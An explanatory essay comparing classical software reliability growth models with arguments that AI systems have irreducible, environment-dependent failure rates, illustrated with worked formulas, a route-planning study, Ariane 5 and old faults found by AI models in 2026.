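# Why AI reliability differs from traditional software reliability: environment dependence and irreducible errors

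## What does software reliability mean, and why is it expected to rise with testing?

Software reliability is the probability that a program works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers began studying it statistically in the early 1970s, fitting curves to records of failures found in testing to predict how a program would perform in use. The field's central expectation is that reliability rises with testing, because testers find faults and programmers remove them, so the chance of failure shrinks towards zero. Some statisticians and engineers argue that the assumptions behind this expectation do not hold for artificial intelligence (AI).

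### The definition

*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) takes its definition of software reliability from a 1991 American National Standards Institute document and identifies failure, time and environment as the definition's key elements.

A failure occurs when a system does not do what it was meant to do. Anyone counting failures must first decide how to judge this, and sources differ. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, compare a program's outputs with its written requirements, so a correct answer delivered too late is a failure if the requirements set a deadline. For Lyu, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the expected service has stopped. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, allow for both views, because a service can fail by departing from its specification or because the specification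 described the job badly.

The period matters because the longer a program runs, the more likely it is to fail. If a program fails on average once in 100 hours, at a constant rate, it has about a 0.90 chance of running for ten hours without failing and a 0.37 chance of running for 100. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, which need not be an hour of clock time. Musa and Ackerman prefer execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, because software cannot fail when it isn't running. Lyu also accepts transactions or test cases as units.

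The conditions are the operating environment, which is everything outside the system that affects its inputs and results, including users, data, tools and physical surroundings. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) agreed with fellow contributor Derek Jones that most analysis tends to ignore this part of the definition.

### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

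A fault is a defect in a system that can cause failures, such as a coding mistake. For example, a program might compute an average by dividing the sum of a list of numbers by the list's length. If the programmer forgot about empty lists, the fault is in the code from the start, but the program fails only when someone submits an empty list and it tries to divide by zero. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it produces a wrong state inside the system and dormant until then. The code does not wear out in the meantime. As IEEE's *Software Reliability* explains, a software failure occurs when a particular input or condition triggers a fault that was in the code all along.

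The averaging program does the same thing every time it receives the same list, but its failures are still uncertain because no engineer knows every future input and every fault. An engineer who did could list the future failures in advance. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, report that computer scientists regularly meet the view that deterministic software rules out statistical reasoning about failures. They reply by distinguishing deterministic behaviour from predictable behaviour. Musa and Ackerman point out that the possible input combinations of any non-trivial program far outnumber the tests anyone could run, and that a single bit may separate an input that works from one that does not.

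The statistician Bev Littlewood, who had published on software reliability since 1973, also argued in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Littlewood, 2015) that the uncertainty comes mainly from the software's interaction with the world outside it. Nick Tudor, who was arguing against him, accepted that the environment was random but concluded that the software itself therefore had no reliability. Littlewood later suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". Reliability is then still a probability, but it belongs to the pair and not to the code alone, which is consistent with Tudor's point. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

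Engineers quantify a system's environment with an operational profile, which lists the demands the system meets in use and how often each occurs. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a method for drawing up a profile and using it to direct development and testing. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of a telephone service. Voice calls answered by a subscriber without a pager make up 0.18 of its operations, similar calls that go unanswered make up 0.17, and fax calls make up 0.15. Other operations make up the rest.

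How much a fault adds to the failure rate depends on the profile. Lyu calls the inputs on which a fault causes a failure the fault's fail set, and the fault adds more to the failure rate when users supply those inputs more often. Suppose a fault makes one fax call in every thousand fail. Under Musa's profile, where fax calls are 15% of operations, it causes 0.15 failures per thousand operations. For a customer whose operations are 60% fax calls, the same code causes 0.60 failures per thousand, four times as many.

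### Reliability growth models

If neither the code nor the operational profile changes, the failure rate stays constant. Musa and Ackerman treat this as the simplest case and give the example of software permanently installed in a computer terminal. Reliability improves only through repair. Lyu gives a sample history of a program being tested and repaired. It failed 24 times in 72 hours, with 16 failures in the first 32 hours and only three in the last 24. A reliability growth model is a statistical model of how the failure rate changes as programmers find and fix faults.

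**Jelinski-Moranda (1972).** One of the first such models is also the plainest. Jelinski and Moranda assumed that:

- the program starts with a fixed number of faults, N;
- every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, and adds the same amount, φ, to the failure rate;
- failures are independent, and the rate stays constant between one failure and the next;
- after each failure a programmer removes the responsible fault at once and adds no new one;
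- testers use the program in the way its later users will.

Before the first failure the rate is therefore φN. Each repair lowers it by φ, until it reaches zero after N repairs. With 100 faults that each add 0.01 failures per hour, the program at first fails about once an hour. When one fault is left, the average wait for the next failure is 100 hours. Sommerville (2008), in *Reliability growth models*, notes that real repairs sometimes introduce new faults, which this model leaves out.

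**Goel-Okumoto (1979).** Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, replaced the staircase with a smooth curve. They treated failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, meaning random events that occur independently of one another at an average rate that may change over time. Write m(t) for the expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing, a for the number expected if testing went on forever, and b for the rate at which each remaining fault shows itself. New failures arrive in proportion to the faults that remain:

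dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

The remainder, a − m(t), thus loses a constant fraction of itself per hour. Since it starts at a, it equals a·e^(−bt) at hour t, which gives

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure rate is the slope of this curve, ab·e^(−bt), and it tends to zero as t grows. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, observes that the formulas match those of Jelinski and Moranda. The models differ in the starting number of faults, which is an exact count for Jelinski and Moranda and an average for Goel and Okumoto.

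**Musa-Okumoto (1984).** Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, dealt with faults of unequal importance. Testers tend to run into the troublesome ones early, so that, as Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, summarises the idea, later fixes do less for reliability than earlier ones. In this model the failure rate starts at λ₀ and falls exponentially with the number of failures so far, at a speed set by a constant θ:

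dm/dt = λ₀·e^(−θm)

Solving this from m(0) = 0 gives

m(t) = (1/θ)·ln(λ₀θt + 1)

and a failure rate of λ₀/(λ₀θt + 1). The logarithm has no upper limit, so the program never runs out of failures, however long testing lasts. Yet the rate still tends to zero, because the failures come ever further apart.

### From failure rate to reliability

A customer usually wants to know the chance of getting through the next x hours, given that testing has already lasted t hours. In a Poisson process, if the expected number of failures in some interval is μ, the probability of exactly k failures is μ^k·e^(−μ)/k!. For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−μ). The expected number between hour t and hour t + x is m(t + x) − m(t), so

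R(x|t) = exp(−(m(t + x) − m(t)))

With a constant rate λ, the expected number is λx and the formula becomes e^(−λx), which gives the 0.90 and 0.37 above. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) applies the general expression to deciding when to release a program, with x as the warranty period.

For the Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 faults and b = 0.01 per hour, the expected number of failures in the ten hours after 500 hours of testing is 100 × (e^(−5) − e^(−5.1)), or about 0.064. The chance of no failures in that time is e^(−0.064), or about 0.938. The same steps give the other rows.

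| Hours of testing | Expected faults remaining | Failures per hour | Chance of ten failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.00007 |
| 100 | 36.8 | 0.37 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 13.5 | 0.14 | 0.276 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.0067 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.000045 | 0.9996 |

The formula also gives the chance that the program never fails again. As x grows without limit, the reliability approaches exp(−a·e^(−bt)), which is about 0.51 after 500 hours of testing and 0.995 after 1,000. In the classical theory, then, more testing brings reliability closer to certainty even over all future use.

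Reliability rises more slowly on the Musa-Okumoto curve. If the curve also starts at one failure per hour, with θ = 0.05, the chance of ten failure-free hours is only about 0.82 after 1,000 hours of testing and takes 10,000 hours to reach 0.98.

### What the conclusion rests on

This conclusion does not require all faults to have the same failure rate. Following work by Miller, Lyu gives each fault i its own failure rate λᵢ. The probability that the fault remains undetected after t hours of testing is e^(−λᵢt), and the program's expected failure rate is the sum of λᵢ·e^(−λᵢt) over all faults. Every term goes to zero as t grows, so for any finite number of faults the expected failure rate does too, provided that repairs work and the operational profile does not change.

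Reaching a low failure rate can take a very long time, though. Pai describes a theory by Bishop and colleagues that links the number of faults left in a program to a worst-case failure rate, and the sum above shows how such a limit can arise. For a given t, the term λ·e^(−λt) is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. A program that started with 100 faults could therefore still fail at up to 0.037 per hour after 1,000 hours of testing, about 800 times the rate in the table. This worst case occurs when every fault is just rare enough to have gone undetected so far.

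Engineers estimate a and b from the failure record. In one system that Musa and Ackerman present, testers had recorded 98 failures in about 11 hours of execution time. Under the fitted model, the expected eventual total was about 105 failures. The estimated failure rate had fallen from about 13 per hour at the start to 0.85, with an upper 95 per cent limit of 1.47. Such estimates can mislead. Lyu reports that the exponential models sometimes give a total barely above the number of failures already seen, which makes the program look nearly finished, and sometimes give an infinite total.

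A good fit does not prove that failures will approach zero, because the formula assumes they will before any data arrive. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a growth curve to 14 days of failures from an IBM product and found no bend in it, but the same curve, extended to 21 days without any new data, bends at about day 14.6. In a separate test on 200 simulated failure histories, a procedure for inferring the number of bends in the underlying process gave a single answer 22 times and was wrong in 11 of them. The shape of a fitted curve beyond the data is weak evidence about the process that produced the failures, and a forecast of near-perfect reliability extends far beyond the data.

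### Written code and trained models

This theory was developed for programs that people write line by line. A handwritten spam filter, for example, might have a rule that marks a message as spam if it comes from an unknown sender and contains the words "wire transfer". If the filter blocks a genuine invoice, a programmer can trace the mistake to that rule and change it.

The designers of a trained model instead choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs match a large set of examples as closely as it can get them. In a very simple trained filter, each word has one parameter, and the filter adds up the parameters of all the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. Nobody wrote a rule about wire transfers, and whether the filter blocks the invoice depends on the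 whole sum. Lowering one word's parameter to let the invoice through also lowers the total for every other message containing that word, which can change whether those messages are blocked. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of parameters or more, and a single parameter seldom has as clear a meaning as it does in this filter.

Ordinary code still surrounds the parameters. It reads the message, carries out the additions and moves the mail, and programmers can find and remove any faults in it as they would in other software. But if that code is correct and the filter still blocks the invoice, programmers have no faulty line to find.

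## What is the argument that AI is different?

The idea that a program can keep failing without containing a faulty line is older than today's trained models. In the 1980s, programmers wrote most AI systems by hand. Some systems applied rules collected from human experts. Others searched through possible plans using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually lead to a good answer but do not guarantee one. In a report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) considered whether the reliability models for ordinary software would work for such programs. Rushby knew of no systematic failure data for any AI software and thought it would be rash to guess. Rushby also recommended separating inherent differences between AI and other software, which call for new techniques, from accidental differences of culture and history, for which engineers can adapt old ones.

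### Failures that debugging cannot remove

Bastani and Chen (1990) argued in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* that AI programs differ inherently from traditional software because they also fail due to the limitations of heuristics and other basic AI techniques. These intrinsic errors come from the method itself, so they remain after programmers have corrected every coding mistake.

Bastani and Chen modified the Musa-Okumoto growth model to allow for such errors. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) describes the modified model as a combination of two independent Poisson processes. The failure rate of one declines over time, as in the classical models, while the failure rate of the other stays fixed. The program's total failure rate is the sum of the two, so it can approach the fixed rate but never fall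 below it. The fixed rate is a residual failure rate, which remains however long testing and fixing continue.

Bastani and Chen listed three further peculiarities of AI programs. It can be hard to classify an output as correct or incorrect. More computing time may improve an answer but delays it. Developers also keep adding to the knowledge an AI program relies on, which can make the program more reliable even if nobody removes a coding mistake. This weakens the idea of a fixed residual rate, because new knowledge might also reduce the errors that remain after debugging. In a later article, *The reliability of embedded AI systems* (1993), Bastani and Chen wrote that most applications, such as game-playing programs, need only a simpler form of their model. They intended the full version for systems that plan and act in real time.

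### The route planner

Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, worked through one such system in detail. A vehicle has to cross an area watched by radar and reach a target within two minutes, before the target can move away. A program on board plans the route, and every second it spends planning leaves a second less for driving. The software can fail in three ways:

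- **Coding failure:** a bug makes the program go wrong.
- **Heuristic failure:** the program runs as written but produces a poor route.
- **Deadline failure:** planning and driving together take more than two minutes.

Write λ1, λ2 and λ3 for the probabilities of these failures on a single mission. If they are independent, the chance of completing N missions without any of them is (1 − λ1)^N × (1 − λ2)^N × (1 − λ3)^N. For small probabilities this is very close to

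R(N) = exp(−(λ1 + λ2 + λ3)N)

As programmers fix bugs during testing, λ1 falls along a Musa-Okumoto curve measured in missions instead of hours. Chen and colleagues assumed that λ2 and λ3 stay constant and estimated both from the test record. For example, if heuristic failures occur on missions 2, 8 and 25, the estimate of λ2 is 3/25, or about one failure in eight missions. Even if programmers remove every bug, the exponent is still −(λ2 + λ3)N, so reliability over N missions stays below 1.

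Chen and colleagues considered this formula pessimistic, because a poor route does not always end in disaster. They therefore gave each heuristic failure a level between 0 and 1. For the vehicle, the level is the total probability that radar detects it along the planned route. The levels add up from mission to mission, and the system counts as failed once their sum exceeds 1. If every poor route carries a detection probability of 0.04, the system tolerates 25 of them and fails on the 26th. The formula then becomes

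R(N) = exp(−(λ1 + λ3)N) × Σ P(n)·G(n)

Here P(n) is the Poisson probability of n heuristic failures in N missions, G(n) is the probability that n levels add up to less than 1, and the sum runs over all n from zero up. Chen and colleagues multiplied the result by the reliability of the vehicle's hardware to get the reliability of the whole vehicle.

They then compared two planning algorithms by simulating 10,000 missions with each, on random maps with 50 to 100 points and three radars. The first, A*, plans the whole route before the vehicle moves. It compares many partial routes to find the complete route with the lowest combined measure of distance and radar exposure. The second, RTA*, picks the next point, moves the vehicle there and then picks again, turning back if necessary. RTA* plans faster but tends to produce worse routes.

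The vehicle was more reliable with RTA* for up to about 2,600 missions, because it missed fewer deadlines. Over longer series it was more reliable with A*, because the radar exposure on RTA*'s routes added up to 1 sooner. Chen and colleagues concluded that a vehicle meant to operate indefinitely would eventually fail with either algorithm.

The 2,600-mission figure is fragile. Reliability was about 0.8 around the crossover, which at a constant failure rate means a little under one failure per 10,000 missions. A simulation of 10,000 missions would therefore have contained very few outright failures to estimate that rate from. The crossover also depends on the rule for adding up partial failures. If small, independent detection probabilities add up to 1, the chance that radar has detected the vehicle at least once is about 63 per cent, yet the rule counts a sum just below 1 as no failure and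 a sum just above 1 as certain failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that other definitions of failure could move the crossover.

Chen and colleagues also recalculated the results for a computer twice as fast. Planning time halved, so the vehicle missed fewer deadlines. Its routes stayed the same, and so did its heuristic failures. A* gained more from the change, and the crossover moved to about 2,500 missions. The errors they called intrinsic thus depended partly on resources, since buying a faster computer could reduce the deadline failures even though correcting the code could not remove them.

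Heuristic failures also depend on choices that developers can revisit. Replacing RTA* with A* made them less frequent, but some remained even though A* always finds the lowest-cost route. In those cases, either every route on the map passed a radar, or the lowest-cost one did because the cost also includes distance. Developers could change how the cost weighs distance against radar, but no planner can find a safe route on a map that has none. Whether an error is intrinsic therefore depends on which things are held fixed, such as the algorithm, the computer, the definition of success or the task itself.

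### From heuristics to machine learning

A* and RTA* are ordinary handwritten code, so the argument up to this point does not depend on trained models. It applies to any program that must settle for an approximate answer. Hong and colleagues, a group of statisticians at Virginia Tech, extended it to machine learning in an article that the journal *Quality Engineering* published in 2023. They also added a claim about the operating environment. Their argument takes up one paragraph and has two premises and a conclusion:

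- **Environment dependence:** the performance of an AI algorithm depends on its operating environment to a larger extent than that of traditional software, whose environment is relatively stable.
- **Intrinsic errors:** an AI algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove.
- **Conclusion:** the classical expectation that enough testing brings reliability ever closer to 1 may fail for AI.

Hong and colleagues use "may" in both the premise about intrinsic errors and the conclusion. They do not test either premise in that paragraph, and they offer Bastani and Chen's two processes as a way to fix the model. The argument is best read as a hypothesis about AI systems, with a proposal for how to model them if it is true.

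Intrinsic errors are enough to establish the conclusion by themselves, provided they cause failures at some positive rate in actual use and developers keep the same method. Environment dependence alone is not enough, because a program with no faults and no intrinsic errors works in every environment its developers specified it for, and if the environment stays the same, testers can gradually find whatever faults matter there.

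When use differs from testing, a fault that the testers' inputs never trigger may have a failure rate well above zero for a customer. Testers never find the fault because its failure rate during testing is zero, so reliability in the test environment can approach 1 while reliability in use stays lower.

The reliability of ordinary software also depends on its environment. Rushby explains reliability in conventional programs with the example of a text editor that has a 0.97 chance of working for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only 0.83 when a hacker does. If failure rates are constant, the editor fails about six times as often for the hacker. The premise therefore has to be that AI depends on its environment "to a larger extent", and supporting that comparison requires measurements of both kinds of software.

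Hong and colleagues give a reason to expect AI reliability to differ from that of traditional software. They treat the training data as partly defining an AI system's environment. If a type of object is missing from those data, the system may not recognise it, and the object lies outside the intended operating environment. The developers may not know the exact limits of that environment because they never wrote them down as a requirement.

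Elsewhere in the article they propose a formula that covers both premises. Suppose a system encounters several types of troublesome event, such as an unfamiliar object, a faulty sensor reading or a deliberate attack. Events of type j arrive at rate λⱼ, which depends on the environment, and each causes a failure with probability pⱼ, which depends on the system's internal properties. The overall failure rate is then

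λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ

Suppose a car meets two unfamiliar objects per thousand miles and mishandles one in ten. Those objects cause 0.2 failures per thousand miles. On roads with ten times as many unfamiliar objects, they cause the same car two failures per thousand miles. Developers can lower both rates by improving how the car handles such objects.

The formula does not establish whether the failure rate ever reaches zero. Hong and colleagues use a logistic function for pⱼ, which can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. This choice guarantees a positive failure rate at any stage of development, as long as troublesome events keep arriving. It does not determine whether further work could push that rate towards zero or would stall at some higher level.

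### How a residual failure rate limits reliability

In the earlier Goel-Okumoto example, a program starts with 100 expected faults and fails about once an hour. Suppose intrinsic errors add a constant residual rate of 0.005 failures per hour, or one every 200 hours. This adds 0.05 expected failures to any ten-hour period, so the chance of getting through ten hours without a failure is multiplied by e^(−0.05), or about 0.951.

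| Hours of testing | Chance of ten failure-free hours, faults only | With 0.005 intrinsic failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 200 | 0.276 | 0.262 |
| 500 | 0.938 | 0.892 |
| 1,000 | 0.9996 | 0.951 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.951 |

After 1,000 hours of testing, almost no faults remain, and further testing makes hardly any difference. The chance of running without failure can never exceed about 0.951, and for longer periods this limit falls to about 0.61 for 100 hours and less than 0.01 for 1,000 hours. With faults alone, the program had a 0.995 chance of never failing again after 1,000 hours of testing, but any constant residual failure rate, however small, reduces that chance to zero.

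Testers would have trouble noticing the residual rate early on. In the first 300 hours they would expect about 95 failures from faults and only 1.5 from intrinsic errors, so a classical growth curve could fit the record well. Intrinsic errors become the more frequent cause of failure only after about 530 hours, when the failure rate from faults falls below the intrinsic rate of 0.005 per hour. A team that trusted the curve might have stopped testing by then.

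How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the residual rate. If it were a thousand times smaller, the limit for ten hours would be about 0.99995, which many users could not tell from perfect reliability. Hong and colleagues do not estimate the rate, and their conclusion could be true of a system that almost never fails. A system could also satisfy the classical theory and still be far too unreliable to use, because its faults take so long to find.

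### Can the classical terms describe AI systems?

The discussion so far has been about whether an AI system's reliability approaches 1, which assumes that the system has a definite reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) question this more basic assumption for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. In an appendix to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they argue that the classical definition of reliability needs three things, all ill-defined for agents built on language models.

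Failure is harder to define for an AI agent, because the agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated constraint. The operational profile is also harder to define. An agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to average its failures. Operating conditions also shift as the surrounding software, the data and the users' behaviour change.

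If Rabanser and colleagues are right, the claims that an agent's reliability tends to 1 and that it can never exceed 0.951 have no definite meaning yet. Rabanser and colleagues do not reject the classical definition. They want researchers eventually to make its terms more precise for agents, as safety standards such as IEC 61508, which sets targets for the probability of dangerous failure, already do for other systems. In the meantime, they propose measuring behaviour that engineers can already observe, such as whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task. They note that software reliability also began with counts of defects and failures, before anyone had a mature theory.

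Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the old definition still works because a language model is software, and the reliability of conventional programs also depends on who uses them and how. For Zhao, the difference is how hard it is to model the users and the conditions of use.

One of Zhao's examples gives some support to the claim that AI depends more on its environment. A programmer can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that "17+25" and "17 + 25" always give the same answer. A language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another with the same meaning. The calculator's operational profile only needs to list the calculations, but for the language model, engineers also need to know how often users choose each wording, or to test a representative sample of wordings.

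Zhao handles the open-ended profile by narrowing the claim. In a hypothetical customer-support service, an assistant answers billing questions but cannot act on an account. The unit of use is one conversation about a billing dispute, and the assessors decide beforehand how it can end and which outcomes count as failures. This makes a probability of failure meaningful for that service and its customers. The approach helps less with an agent that strangers can send anywhere on the web with any instruction, the case Rabanser and colleagues have in mind. An operator could make such an agent easier to assess by restricting what it may do, but that would make it somewhat less useful.

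Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also hold that established methods still apply if engineers reinterpret some terms, and that a reliability engineer does not need a new statistical method to begin. Repair can mean retraining a model, revising a policy or tightening limits on what a system may do. Stress, which in hardware tests might mean heat or vibration, can mean reworded inputs, malicious content or changes in the documents a system searches. Engineers can measure exposure, the amount of use in which failures could occur, in miles, task-hours or calls to a tool.

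Yili Hong co-wrote both this article and the one from 2021, and the two positions are compatible. A growth model can include a constant term for intrinsic errors, and engineers can still estimate it by the usual methods if they have enough data. With that term, however, the failure rate is no longer guaranteed to approach zero.

The assumptions behind the old terms also need to hold for the new ones. The Jelinski-Moranda model assumes that a repair adds no new faults, but retraining a model, such as the spam filter, may cause new failures as well as prevent old ones. Pan and colleagues allow for this by having engineers compare failure records before and after each change. Whether retraining counts as a repair in the classical sense depends on the result.

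## Does ordinary software lose its faults in practice?

Repairs to ordinary software can also cause new failures. The contrast with AI depends on the assumptions that programmers eventually remove the faults in conventional programs and that these programs run in a relatively stable environment. Evidence from operating systems, a rocket and widely used open-source code contradicts parts of both assumptions.

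### Why rare faults stay in a program

Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, considered whether IBM's customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet affected them. Adams modelled each fault as causing failures at random, at its own rate. Most of the benefit came from fixing a relatively small number of faults that caused failures often, which users met early in a product's life. Each of the many other faults caused failures very rarely.

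For example, suppose a program has ten faults that each cause a failure once every 1,000 hours, and 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once every ten million hours. Removing the first ten prevents 99 per cent of the failures but leaves 99 per cent of the faults.

Adams concluded that once code has had some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should usually wait for a newly reported fault to cause trouble before installing the fix, because a fix can contain a design error. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software measurement specialist Capers Jones, who estimated that about 7 per cent of repairs add a new defect, and over 20 per cent in some very complex and poorly structured applications.

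Suppose a fix removes one of the rare faults above but has a 7 per cent chance of adding a fault that causes one failure every 100,000 hours. On average, the fix prevents one failure every ten million hours and causes seven. Leaving a known fault in place can therefore be better for the customer.

### How often repairs fail

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system with a 12-year history. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the relevant source files wrote 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes, so assigning fixes to developers who know the code might prevent some of them. Operating systems are unusually complicated, so these percentages may not apply to simpler programs.

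A fix for a faulty fix can also be faulty. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,579 bugs that broke previously working features for *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*. They studied chains in which the fix for one such bug introduces the next.

Reliability growth models can allow for this. As early as 1986, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Software Dependability Assessment Methods* by Prater, Hitt and Eldredge, included a "generalized imperfect debugging model" among those suitable for real-time software. A simple way to see the effect is to modify the Goel-Okumoto curve. Suppose each repair removes one fault but adds q new ones on average, which are as easy to find as the old ones. The expected number of faults remaining after t hours is then

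a·e^(−b(1−q)t)

With 100 faults and b = 0.01 per hour, as before, setting q = 0.2 lowers the chance of ten failure-free hours after 500 hours of testing from 0.938 to 0.839. After 1,000 hours of testing, it lowers the chance from 0.9996 to 0.997. The failure rate still tends to zero for any q below 1. Bad repairs at roughly the frequency Yin and colleagues found would therefore slow the growth in reliability but not limit it, unless the new faults were much harder to find than the old ones.

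A limit does appear if developers decide not to repair something. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence systems published by the National Academies, describes models that divide the ways a system can fail into two types. Engineers leave Type A failure modes alone, often because a fix would be too expensive or impractical. They correct Type B modes, but each correction removes only a fraction d of that mode's failure rate, called the fix effectiveness factor. If λ_A is the total rate of the Type A modes and λᵢ the rate of each Type B mode, the rate after one round of corrections is

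λ_A + Σ(1 − dᵢ)λᵢ

If Type A modes cause 0.002 failures per hour, Type B modes cause 0.010, and each correction is 80 per cent effective, the system still fails 0.004 times per hour after engineers correct the Type B modes. They could correct those modes again, but the 0.002 from Type A would remain. This remainder is mathematically the same kind of constant term that Bastani and Chen added for intrinsic errors, although here it comes from a decision about cost.

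### Old faults that AI models found in 2026

In 2026, AI models began finding large numbers of faults that decades of testing had missed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a language model from the AI company Anthropic had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In the same period of about a month, the model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. Both were vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker can exploit.

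Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily by fuzzing, feeding the program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. They missed the fault because triggering it requires a video frame divided into 65,536 slices, and real video has only a handful per frame. The original mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010.

*Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another case, in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Firmware is the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, and that neither security auditors nor fuzzing projects had noticed the fault. *Google and Anthropic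 AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that a Google model found it in May and an Anthropic model found it independently in September. Developers had corrected the code by early December, but most servers had not yet received new firmware.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked. As far as the company knew, maintainers had patched 629, or about 12 per cent of those reported. Anthropic has said that the main bottleneck is the human work of assessing, reporting and patching these faults, now that finding them is much easier.

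Even a patch may not reach every copy of the code. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a critical blog post, argues that an AI model's celebrated discovery of a fault in FreeBSD was simply retrieval of a 2007 fix from its training data. The post traces the fault to code that FreeBSD shared with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT corrected its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the uncorrected code in 2008 and kept it for 17.5 years.

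These discoveries are consistent with the growth models, which allow very rare faults to survive long testing. They also do not show that the programs often failed in ordinary use. Someone playing normal videos would hardly ever trigger the FFmpeg fault, but an attacker can construct the necessary frame.

### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4.

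Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Both ran the same software, including a routine that aligned the systems before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could resume after a brief hold in the countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need this feature, but its developers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

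The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket's main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

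The developers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables that might cause it, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and partly to limit the load on the computer. Their belief was correct for the velocity value on Ariane 4's trajectory. The same code therefore had practically no chance of failing this way on Ariane 4, but was certain to do so on the trajectory Ariane 5 flew. Its reliability depended far more on its environment than that of Rushby's text editor, which fails about six times as often for a hacker as for a secretary.

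The project partners knew Ariane 5's planned trajectory but had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem.

Smaller changes in the environment can also undo apparent progress. The National Research Council describes a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures and then test at high ones. Its reliability may fall even though it now has fewer ways to fail. The Council concludes that reliability growth is "specific to the conditions of use". It also reproduces a planning curve with a target of 90 hours between failures at the end of development, in order to achieve 81 hours in the first operational test.

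Growth models for software have the same limitation. According to *Good enough reliability models*, an article on a software engineering blog, nearly all the data behind them come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. The evidence that modern conventional software follows the classical curves is therefore also limited.

### Faults that depend on timing

A deterministic program is certain to give the same result for the same input only if the computer's memory contents and the order of events are also the same. If either varies, the program can succeed once and then fail on a request that looks the same to the user.

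Suppose a ticket website has 100 seats left and two people buy one at the same moment. For each sale, the program reads the number 100, subtracts one and stores 99. It has sold two seats but recorded only one sale, and will eventually sell a seat that does not exist. The mistake occurs only if the second sale reads the number before the first has stored the new one.

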